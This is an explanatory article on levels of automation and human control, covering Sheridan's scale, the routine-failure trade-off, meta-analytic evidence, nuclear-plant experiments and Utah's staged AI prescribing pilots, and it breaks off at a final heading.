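# How the level of automation affects human control, and what experiments show about switching levels

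## Levels of automation, human agency and switching

Automation is technology that does all or part of a task that a person used to do or could do. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, and an infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a steady rate. Most such machines still need a person to set the goal, approve a step, keep watch or take over when something goes wrong, and somebody has to decide how much the person should do. In human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, the level of automation is how much of a given function the machine does without the person.

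Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, say it is hard in practice to give each function to the person or the machine according to which does it better. This rule also ignores what happens to the person afterwards. A machine that speeds up ordinary work can leave the person using it slow to react when it fails. Someone who copes well with failures may still have little say in what happens the rest of the time. Speed, handling of failures and human control are therefore separate questions, and an experiment on one may not measure the other two.

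### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls remotely. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no computer of the time could do the work alone, so the problem was how to divide it between person and computer. The scale has ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help and the person makes every decision. At level 5, the computer carries out an action if the person approves it. At level 6, it gives the person a set time to veto the action before going ahead. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

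Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. The machine may propose exactly the same action at both levels, but if the person is busy or distracted, the action goes through only at level 6.

A medical trial in Utah is now moving down this road one stage at a time. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes it, an AI system from the company Nolla Health chooses creams and other topical treatments for adults with acne. For the first 100 patients a physician approves each prescription before it goes out, which is level 5. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily, roughly the scale's level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. After that a physician looks at a weekly sample. The scale has no exact place for sampling.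 A prescription outside the sample is perhaps nearest to level 8, where the computer informs people only if they ask. (Researchers have since proposed separate levels for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.)

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

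When a patient's blood pressure falls after a major operation, staff often give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and adjust the drip rate to keep the pressure within a target range. If the hospital automates only information gathering, a monitor measures the pressure and sounds an alert when it drops below a set value. The nurse no longer has to watch the screen, and gives up one decision, which is what is worth noticing. After an alert, the nurse still has to judge whether the reading is real, work out why the pressure fell, decide what to do, and do it.

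If software also analyses the readings and reports a diagnosis, such as widened blood vessels rather than bleeding, the clinician starts from that diagnosis instead of working one out from the readings. The clinician can still reject it, and still chooses the treatment.

Software at the next stage recommends giving norepinephrine at a particular rate. Hornbæk and colleagues point out that any machine that selects an action relies on assumptions about costs and values, even if its designers never stated them. Here, the assumption is about how much low blood pressure to accept in order to give less of the drug. The clinician's control over the decision depends on the level of automation. At level 4, the clinician can weigh the recommendation against other options. At level 5, the clinician can only approve or reject it, and at level 6, can only veto it before a countdown ends.

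Delivery comes last. An ordinary pump that holds the rate a nurse has typed in automates only the action. A closed-loop pump also measures the pressure and works out a new rate, which it delivers without waiting for the clinician's approval. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes such a system as sensors, a control algorithm and an actuator that together adjust a bodily variable by feedback. The clinician still decides whether the patient should be on the pump, which drug and target to use, and when to switch it off.

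Each stage can be automated to a different level. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the physician. To compare such designs, researchers use the degree of automation, which increases with a higher level or a later stage. This ordering doesn't work when one system has a high level of automation at an early stage and another has a low level at a late stage. For example, researchers have no agreed scale for ranking a fully automatic diagnosis against a tentative suggestion about treatment.

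### Three meanings of human agency

"Human agency" can mean the decisions a person makes, their ability to take back control, or their feeling of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency. The three often occur together, so researchers can easily measure one and report another.

On a quiet night with the pump's closed loop running, the nurse makes almost no dosing decisions but can still keep the ability to take back control. A nurse who has followed the trend, knows why the pump has been raising the dose and is practised at adjusting it by hand can take over in seconds.

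Suppose the hospital replaces the closed loop with software that recommends each new rate and waits for the nurse to press a button. Formally, the nurse now decides every dose. But after the nurse has approved forty recommendations without checking them, the software is in effect setting the doses, though the nurse may well still feel in charge. Conversely, a nurse adjusting a drip by hand in an emergency makes every decision but may feel no control over events.

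Hornbæk and colleagues recount a 1997 debate in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman defended interfaces that people operate directly, partly because their users "feel in charge". Their chapter treats the principle that a human should have final control as a separate matter, which it calls the authority problem. An interface could make users feel in charge without giving them final control, or the reverse.

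Final control also depends on timing and knowledge. In Utah, a doctor who reviews a prescription after the system has issued it can correct the treatment but may be too late to prevent its first use. A nurse with a stop button can halt the pump at once, but must then choose a rate, perhaps without knowing what happened to the patient over the last two hours. Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they no longer follow the process well enough to take over promptly.

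Such a person lacks situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For the nurse, that would mean seeing that the pressure is low, realising that the drug has stopped working and expecting danger within minutes. In one common test, experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask the participant about the state of the task. Other experimenters infer awareness from behaviour, such as missing a warning. These methods can measure different things, so two experiments that both report a loss of situation awareness may not have found the same loss.

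### How a level can be badly chosen

A level of automation is too high when the person's remaining role does not let them catch the machine's errors in time. How serious this is depends on how often the machine errs and how much harm an error does. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, so they did not agree with up to 4 percent. That rate of disagreement may be tolerable for acne creams but would be alarming for norepinephrine.

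Utah requires more of Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the physician's agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent. The next 1,000 are reviewed after they reach the pharmacy, with a threshold of 99 percent, followed by monthly random samples. Raising the threshold makes sense if the human check is getting weaker, but agreement rates don't reveal mistakes that the physician and the AI both make.

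A level of automation can also be too low, leaving people more work than they can do well. Dosing norepinephrine by hand is an example, because clinicians have other tasks and blood pressure can change while they do them. The 2026 review *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reports that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure, and that infusions are outside their target range for about half of treatment time.

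*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled five randomised trials, with 176 patients in total, that compared closed-loop dosing with manual dosing. The automatic systems kept patients within the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and cut the time with low blood pressure by about 18 points, a large gain in routine performance. It is unclear whether patients came to less harm, because the data on major adverse events are compatible with anything from an 85 percent fall to more than a tripling. The review did not set out to collect outcomes on how staff coped when a controller failed, so it provides no evidence on the other two questions.

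Researchers usually measure a person's workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and a higher score means more workload. *SAHRTA* (2020), a paper on teams of people and robots, warns of overload at low levels of automation and of underload at high ones, where people have too little to do. The questionnaire alone cannot show whether a low score means that automation has relieved the person or that their attention is drifting.

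Automation can also be applied at the wrong stage. If nurses on a ward miss falls in blood pressure, they need a better alert, and software that recommends a drug after someone has noticed the fall will not help much. The mismatch is more dangerous when a machine acts well on a problem nobody has diagnosed. If a patient is bleeding internally, a closed-loop pump may keep the pressure on target by adding norepinephrine, which removes the sign that would have alerted the staff. A display showing the rising dose might reveal the problem. The FDA counts lack of transparency among the hazards of these devices, along with automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's information without checking it.

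### Who may change the level

The right level of automation may change during a task. For example, a nurse might want the pump to dose automatically during quiet hours but prefer to dose by hand when the patient's condition changes. There are four possible arrangements, which differ in who may change the level during the task.

| Arrangement | Who may change the level | With the blood-pressure pump |
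|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | Nobody | The pump runs in closed loop throughout |
| Adaptable automation (in robotics, human-initiative control) | Only the person | The nurse switches between closed loop and dosing by hand |
| Adaptive automation (in robotics, robot-initiative control) | Only the machine | The pump takes over dosing when its software detects an overloaded nurse, and later hands it back |
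| Mixed-initiative control | Both | Either the nurse or the pump can make the switch |

The terms "adaptable" and "adaptive" are easily confused, and a machine that adjusts itself is not necessarily either. A closed-loop pump continually changes the dose, but its automation is fixed as long as the division of work between pump and nurse stays the same. An adaptive system changes that division in response to a signal. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) lists the state of the environment, the state of the person and how well the task is going as possible signals.

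Utah's acne trial changes its level of automation on a schedule its designers set in advance, so the level is fixed for any single prescription. The psychiatric programme is closer to mixed initiative, because either the AI or the patient can trigger a switch, though only toward less automation. The AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other things.

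A switch also does not have to be all or nothing. Hornbæk and colleagues borrow a comparison with riding a horse. On a familiar path, the rider keeps a loose rein and gives only the general direction. When the horse goes wrong, the rider tightens the rein and guides it closely. The horse can signal back the whole time. Many partly self-driving cars, by contrast, give control to either the driver or the machine, with little in between.

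### The views in dispute

Some researchers favor a moderate level of automation, especially for decisions. They rely on the routine-failure trade-off, the claim that more automation improves performance while it works and worsens it when it fails. Others expect more from better displays and feedback than from a different level, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, accept that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, want people to change the level themselves by delegating tasks to the machine, much as a supervisor delegates to staff. Advocates of adaptive automation would let the machine change the level, so that it could take on more work before a person is overloaded and return work before the person loses attention. Supporters of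 mixed initiative would let both the person and the machine change the level, hoping that each will catch what the other misses.

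## The case for limiting the level of automation

The case for limiting automation begins with the work it leaves to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants where a control system handles normal operation and an operator handles abnormal conditions. Engineers often automate because they think operators are unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, including faults that no engineer foresaw. Bainbridge thought this gave people an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support in doing them.

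Most of the work left to the operator is watching the machine and taking over from it. People are bad at watching. Bainbridge cites laboratory work from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an airliner that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps wrongly set. The crew relied on a warning system that failed to sound, and only one person on board survived the crash.

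Watching a machine make decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge calls it an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. It is also unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer's decision if it was too poor to make that decision.

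An operator who takes over from automation needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes this knowledge as a set of predictions and half-made decisions, which is more than a list of readings and takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who gets an alarm after three quiet hours doesn't have that time. Manual skill also fades when people don't use it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

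Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with an engine that gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer do so, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three technology-dependent fields, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

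Bainbridge's paper does not argue for moderate automation, though people often cite it as if it did. She suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, she argued for more automation, with a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, because no operator could react in time. The argument that these ironies justify limiting the level of automation came later, largely from Mica Endsley and colleagues.

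### From less work to a worse response

The argument for limiting automation is that people check less when automation leaves them with less to do. They then know less about what is happening, so they respond late or wrongly when the machine fails. If this is right, giving people back part of the work should lead them to check more, know more about what is happening, and respond better to failures.

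In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, software that recommends decisions from stored rules. They varied how much of the decision participants kept, and then the expert system failed. After the failure, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide on their own. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

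Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People understand a route better when they work it out themselves than when they look at a finished one. A passive operator may already be looking at all the right displays, in which case telling them to pay more attention would do little, but giving them a decision to make might help a lot.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in Berlin in which 56 engineering students trained to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When faults such as leaking or blocked valves occurred in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, the students had to find each cause, order the right repair and keep the air within limits by hand during the repair.

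One group did all this unaided. A second had software that diagnosed the fault, a third had software that also listed the actions to take, and a fourth had software that carried out those actions once the student confirmed. In routine use, almost 100 percent of the aided students' diagnoses were correct, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group over the same period. A correct repair order took 21 seconds on average with the most automated aid and about 28 with the other two.

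The experimenters had told the students that the software was not perfect and that they should check it before ordering a repair. When it then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid still accepted it. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Checking less only partly explains why students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 who did, 7 had skipped readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every relevant reading and still missed the contradiction. Those who accepted the diagnosis had spent less time on each reading than those who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, which fits the idea of passive processing quite well.

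It fits less well with the idea that a lower level of automation protects people. The share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis was 43 percent when the software only diagnosed, 50 percent when it also recommended actions, and 36 percent when it carried them out too. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The argument's first step, that automation leaves people with less to do, is also doubtful. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002), 16 certified controllers directed simulated traffic with paper strips, with electronic strips that flagged conflicts, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out plans. More automation raised the controllers' workload and lowered their situation awareness. Eye tracking suggests this was partly because the controller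 who handled flight data and planning looked less at the radar and more at the tool. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they preferred the more automated conditions. In one summary of the results, awareness was lowest with the limited version of the tool, which weakens the case for an intermediate level of automation.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) supports the moderate view better. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they had to stay on a path, correct abnormal instrument readings and destroy ground targets. Only the targeting could be automated. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired. With full automation, the computer also fired. Pilots reacted faster to abnormal instrument readings with partial automation than with full automation, even though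 full automation left them one less action to perform.

Hancock had told the pilots that they would have to report how many targets the computer had hit correctly, so they could not ignore it. Under full automation, they therefore had to watch constantly instead of taking a brief action. Pilots who didn't have to watch might have done better, but they would not have known what the weapons were doing.

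### Which part of the work to hand over

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tried to find out which parts of a task a machine can take over without making it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. Their 1997 paper describes what is evidently the same experiment more fully. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points by eliminating boxes and lost points for each one that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a plan.

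The two researchers used their own ten-level scale, whose levels mean different things from Sheridan and Verplank's. It divides the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The person and the computer share the monitoring at levels 2 to 9.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
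| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation (computer also monitors) | Computer | Computer | Computer |

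Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student worked by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to test situation awareness.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. Kaber and Endsley thought this shared planning might have overloaded the students. The computer's help with planning also had an advantage, since the fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8.

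After a failure, students who had been working at levels 3 and 8 took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Both levels let people queue up work for the computer in advance. Kaber and Endsley attribute the poorer recovery to students thinking about future boxes and paying too little attention to the present ones. Students who had still been choosing targets one at a time recovered better. Automating the execution of the task therefore helped in normal running but hurt recovery. Level 3 had both effects and is perhaps the clearest example of this trade-off in the early experiments.

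However, more automation was not always worse. Recovery was notably poor at level 3, which is low on the scale, but not at levels 9 and 10. Situation awareness was the opposite of what was predicted, as students understood the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared the selection, than at the other levels, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the time the automation freed.

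The failures were also easy to recognise. The computer stopped and the student had to work by hand, with nothing to diagnose. When a machine keeps working but gives wrong answers, as in the Berlin experiment, someone who is quick to resume manual work may still be slow to realise that it's needed.

### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments of this size support few firm conclusions. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers analyzed ranks instead.

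They first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by how well people did. In the second ranking, two conditions tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if every step up in automation brings a better result, −1 if every step brings a worse one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

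The Berlin experiment shows that a strong correlation can come from a small loss, as long as the loss is statistically significant and falls at the top of the scale. After the students had used their aids for three sessions, they went back to running the life-support system by hand. Those whose software had diagnosed faults or recommended actions kept the oxygen within limits better than at the start, presumably through practice. Those whose software had also carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. Of the three possible pairs of aids, one is a tie, and in the other two the students who had used the more automated aid did worse. Corrected for the tie, tau is −2 divided by the square root of 3 × 2, or −0.82, the value in the meta-analysis.

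Averaging over the experiments gave these results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

As predicted, more automation went with better routine work, but also with worse manual work after a breakdown and poorer awareness. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

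The evidence for the gain is much stronger than the evidence for the losses. Only nine experiments measured how well people returned to manual work. Five found that they did worse with more automation, three found practically no relation and one suggested that they did better. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Endsley and Kaber ran both of the experiments that found an improvement, the one with the boxes and a later one.

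The tests were also one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had a prediction, but it halves the p-values. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 for the return to manual work and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The routine result would still be clearly significant. Most of the participants were also students, and licensed operators later tested in a nuclear plant simulator did not show the trade-off.

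The meta-analysis does not support a rule such as "keep automation moderate". Onnasch and colleagues report no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. They propose a boundary between systems that only analyse information and systems that also select an action. In the six of 18 experiments that compared the two, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, while the correlation with performance after a return to manual work fell to −0.90. They conclude that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if handling breakdowns matters a great deal.

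Their reason resembles the one Endsley and Kiris gave. People remember things better when they produce them than when they read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Operators who have to choose an action must first understand the situation, and they still understand it when the machine stops. They can skip this step if the machine chooses the action for them.

This is plausible, but −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. The individual results imply that only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, measured the return to manual work. One is the life-support experiment, in which students whose software selected actions recovered as well as those whose software only diagnosed. The loss appeared when the software carried out the actions. That is one stage later than the proposed boundary, and the same stage at which Endsley and Kaber's students had trouble.

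Experiments with wrong advice also support the boundary. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots who met icing in flight. One aid showed the pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in command and control decisions, where wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the software recommended one specific option.

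Some evidence goes against limiting automation. Lorenz and colleagues, using an earlier version of the life-support task, compared software that recommended actions with software that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the more automated version did better when they returned to manual work. They had spent more time checking the diagnoses, possibly because they knew the software would act without them. Manzey and colleagues point out that time pressure and practice also differed between the conditions, so the level of automation may not explain the result.

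### When the gain is worth the risk

Which level to choose depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does, so the trade-off alone would not settle the choice even if it were certain. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected value to analyze the related choice of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They combine the probability of a failure with each side's rates of misses and false alarms and the harm or benefit of each outcome. A simpler version of this calculation is enough to compare levels.

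In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant can buy one of three systems. System A diagnoses faults and leaves the response to the operator. System B also recommends a response, which the operator carries out. System C both diagnoses faults and carries out the response itself.

| System | Loss per shift if the software works | Loss per shift if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| B | $1,000 | $20,000 |
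| C | $400 | $80,000 |

If the software fails on a fraction *p* of shifts, the expected loss per shift is (1 − *p*) × the loss when it works + *p* × the loss when it fails. Compared with B, system C saves $600 on a shift when the software works and costs an extra $60,000 on a shift when it fails. Their expected losses are equal when *p* = 600 / (600 + 60,000), which is about 0.0099, or one shift in 101.

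If the software fails once in 1,000 shifts, C is better, with an expected loss of about $480 against $1,019 for B. If it fails once in 50, B is better, with an expected loss of $1,380 against $1,992 for C. A and B break even at one failure in 11 shifts. B, the middle system, is therefore the best choice when the software fails on between about 1 and 9 percent of shifts.

The middle system may have no such range. Suppose a failure under B costs $70,000, because operators who follow recommendations are nearly as lost as those who follow nothing. B is then never the cheapest, and the plant should buy C if failures are rarer than about one shift in 45 and A if they are more common. The routine-failure trade-off still holds across all three systems. A moderate level is the cheapest only if it provides much of the routine gain without most of the failure cost, and ranks cannot show whether it does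 because they don't measure the size of either.

The cost of a failure may also depend on the failure rate, although the calculation treats the two as independent. According to Bainbridge, operators stop monitoring a machine properly once it has worked for a long time. Suppose the maker of C cuts failures from one shift in 50 to one in 500. With the figures in the table, this makes C better than B instead of worse. But if operators become so used to smooth running that the extra cost of a failure under C rises from $60,000 to $600,000, the break-even point moves to about one shift in 1,000, and B is still better.

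## The case that design matters more than the level

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in Canada and Norway, doubt that results from students, on tasks that take a few hours to learn, apply to power plant operators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues used anyone but students. More automation went with better routine performance in one of the four, worse performance in another, and no significant difference in the other two. None showed the predicted loss of awareness. But some of the four had only a handful of participants per condition, so they could easily have missed a real loss.

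Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a real plant has a definite level of automation. A nuclear plant has interlocks that block unsafe actions, controllers that hold temperatures and pressures steady, and programs that switch groups of components on and off, all working at once. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe trying to calculate the level in six simulated scenarios from records of which devices were active and for how long. They could classify the scenarios in almost any way, depending on the formula. Several airlines had a similar problem and dropped policies based on a fixed ladder of levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently.

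This is a fair complaint about rating a whole plant or cockpit on one scale. It is weaker when designers automate a single, clearly defined job to different degrees, as in the critics' best-known experiment.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reanalysed a 2002 experiment by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through the steps of a procedure. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three increasing degrees of automation.

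Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenario in a 2024 reply to their critics. For about half an hour, each crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, because its next step required conditions that the stuck valve prevented. The remedy was to close a separate block valve, which was not obvious to many crews.

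A second fault, such as a leak or a loss of electrical power to a valve, then activated the relief system. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again while the same valve was still faulty.

According to the routine-failure trade-off, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse. Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction.

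Another Halden experiment, from 2009, supports the same conclusion. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who were new to this arrangement helped when something failed. Researchers searched the records for moments when people had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After process experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the study had no condition with less automation, so we can't tell from it whether operators would have done better with more to do.

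### The reply from defenders of the trade-off

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the stuck-valve experiment. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the meta-analysis.

They argued that this was the wrong kind of failure to test the trade-off, which concerns what happens when automation breaks down or gives bad advice. A valve broke, but the procedure system worked correctly. When software for managing faults is working, it may well help people more by doing more.

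This objection is partly right. The crew did lose the software's help, and it makes little difference to them whether the software or a valve caused this. But the software only stopped; it did not recommend a wrong step or report an open valve as closed. The experiment is therefore closer to Endsley and Kaber's, in which the computer stopped and students took over, than to the Berlin experiment, in which the software gave a wrong diagnosis. It did not test whether licensed operators catch wrong advice.

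Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference. In *The Harder They Fall?*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) accepted that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, might have been low for response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on either measure (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 0.94. That estimate assumes an effect of a particular size, so they could still have missed a smaller loss, but the larger analysis resolves most of the objection.

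A related worry is that only the first stuck valve could have surprised the crews, since every crew met one in all four scenarios. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that crews did not simply learn the solution. Some never found it, and others used it late or failed to use it again in the next scenario. The task was evidently hard enough to reveal a difference due to automation, but so much variation between crews makes such a difference harder to see.

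The finding that awareness rose is the weakest part of the experiment. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often their ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

Skraaning and Jamieson answer that freezing a realistic simulation to ask questions may disrupt the work, that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control, and that the meta-analysis also accepted indirect measures. These are good reasons to distrust other findings about awareness too, but a rating of importance still doesn't measure what people knew at the time.

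The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. A test for a linear increase in awareness gave p = 0.01, while the overall comparison of the four conditions gave p = 0.05. The degrees of freedom in the 2018 talk imply that both tests treated 22 operators as independent, even though they worked in only eight crews and members of each crew experienced the same events.

The more the procedure system did, the worse operators rated their cooperation with it and the more out-of-the-loop difficulty they reported. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight, since they bear directly on the question. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the ratings may reflect a dislike of automation or unfamiliarity with the software. Either way, the ratings don't contradict the response times, because a crew can handle a fault as well as before and still feel less able to follow what is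 going on.

The remaining objection is correct. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it tested only the predicted loss and could not show whether automation improved routine performance without that loss. An earlier experiment in a simulator at the French utility EDF measured both routine and failure performance. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. This pattern supports the critics, but the degrees of freedom imply only six participants. Most of them were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone.

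Other nuclear research supports the defenders' position on awareness. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

The critics have shown that designers should not assume a loss in every workplace, but not that expert operators are immune to it. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the trade-off is a universal prediction, so its defenders must either demonstrate it in realistic settings or revise it. That seems too strict, since a tendency can be real without appearing everywhere. But designers then need to know where it appears, and the meta-analysis contains little information about that.

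### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve grew into a wider one about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. A definition limited to faults in the automation itself leaves out accidents in which the automation worked as its designers intended. If any unexpected behaviour counts, almost every bad outcome qualifies, and experimenters cannot agree on what they are testing.

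Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, uses the example of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the flight-control software worked as designed but acted on unreliable input, and the pilots could not control it. He and Jamieson divide the failures that automation causes into three types.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation itself breaks or has a programming error | It loses its power supply |
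| Systemic | The automation works badly with the equipment or other software around it | It hides the failure of a component |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | It enters a mode that operators don't expect |

The narrow definition is inadequate because it excludes a standard example in the case for limiting automation, the Boeing 747 whose autopilot masked a failing engine but never broke itself. Anyone who counts that incident as evidence for the trade-off cannot dismiss an experiment merely because the fault began in the equipment. There is still an important difference between the two cases, since the autopilot kept running and hid the fault, whereas the procedure system stopped.

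According to Skraaning and Jamieson, many of the fifteen commentaries on the 2024 paper called for more realistic failures in experiments, and none defended the current choice of failures. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 studies of automated driving in one of these commentaries. In 82 of the studies, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two involved a systemic failure. This supports the complaint that experiments lack variety. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge that it also weakens their suggestion that researchers study almost nothing but sudden, unexplained breakdowns.

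Endsley criticized the 2020 experiment again in another commentary, arguing among other things that the crews had no second task competing for their attention. Skraaning and Jamieson call this claim "grossly incorrect", because the crews had to monitor the plant and deal with several accumulating problems at once.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues for moving the discussion away from types of failure altogether. On this view, the main job of human factors is to specify how a display shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. This idea is much older than the dispute about levels.

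### Feedback instead of a lower level

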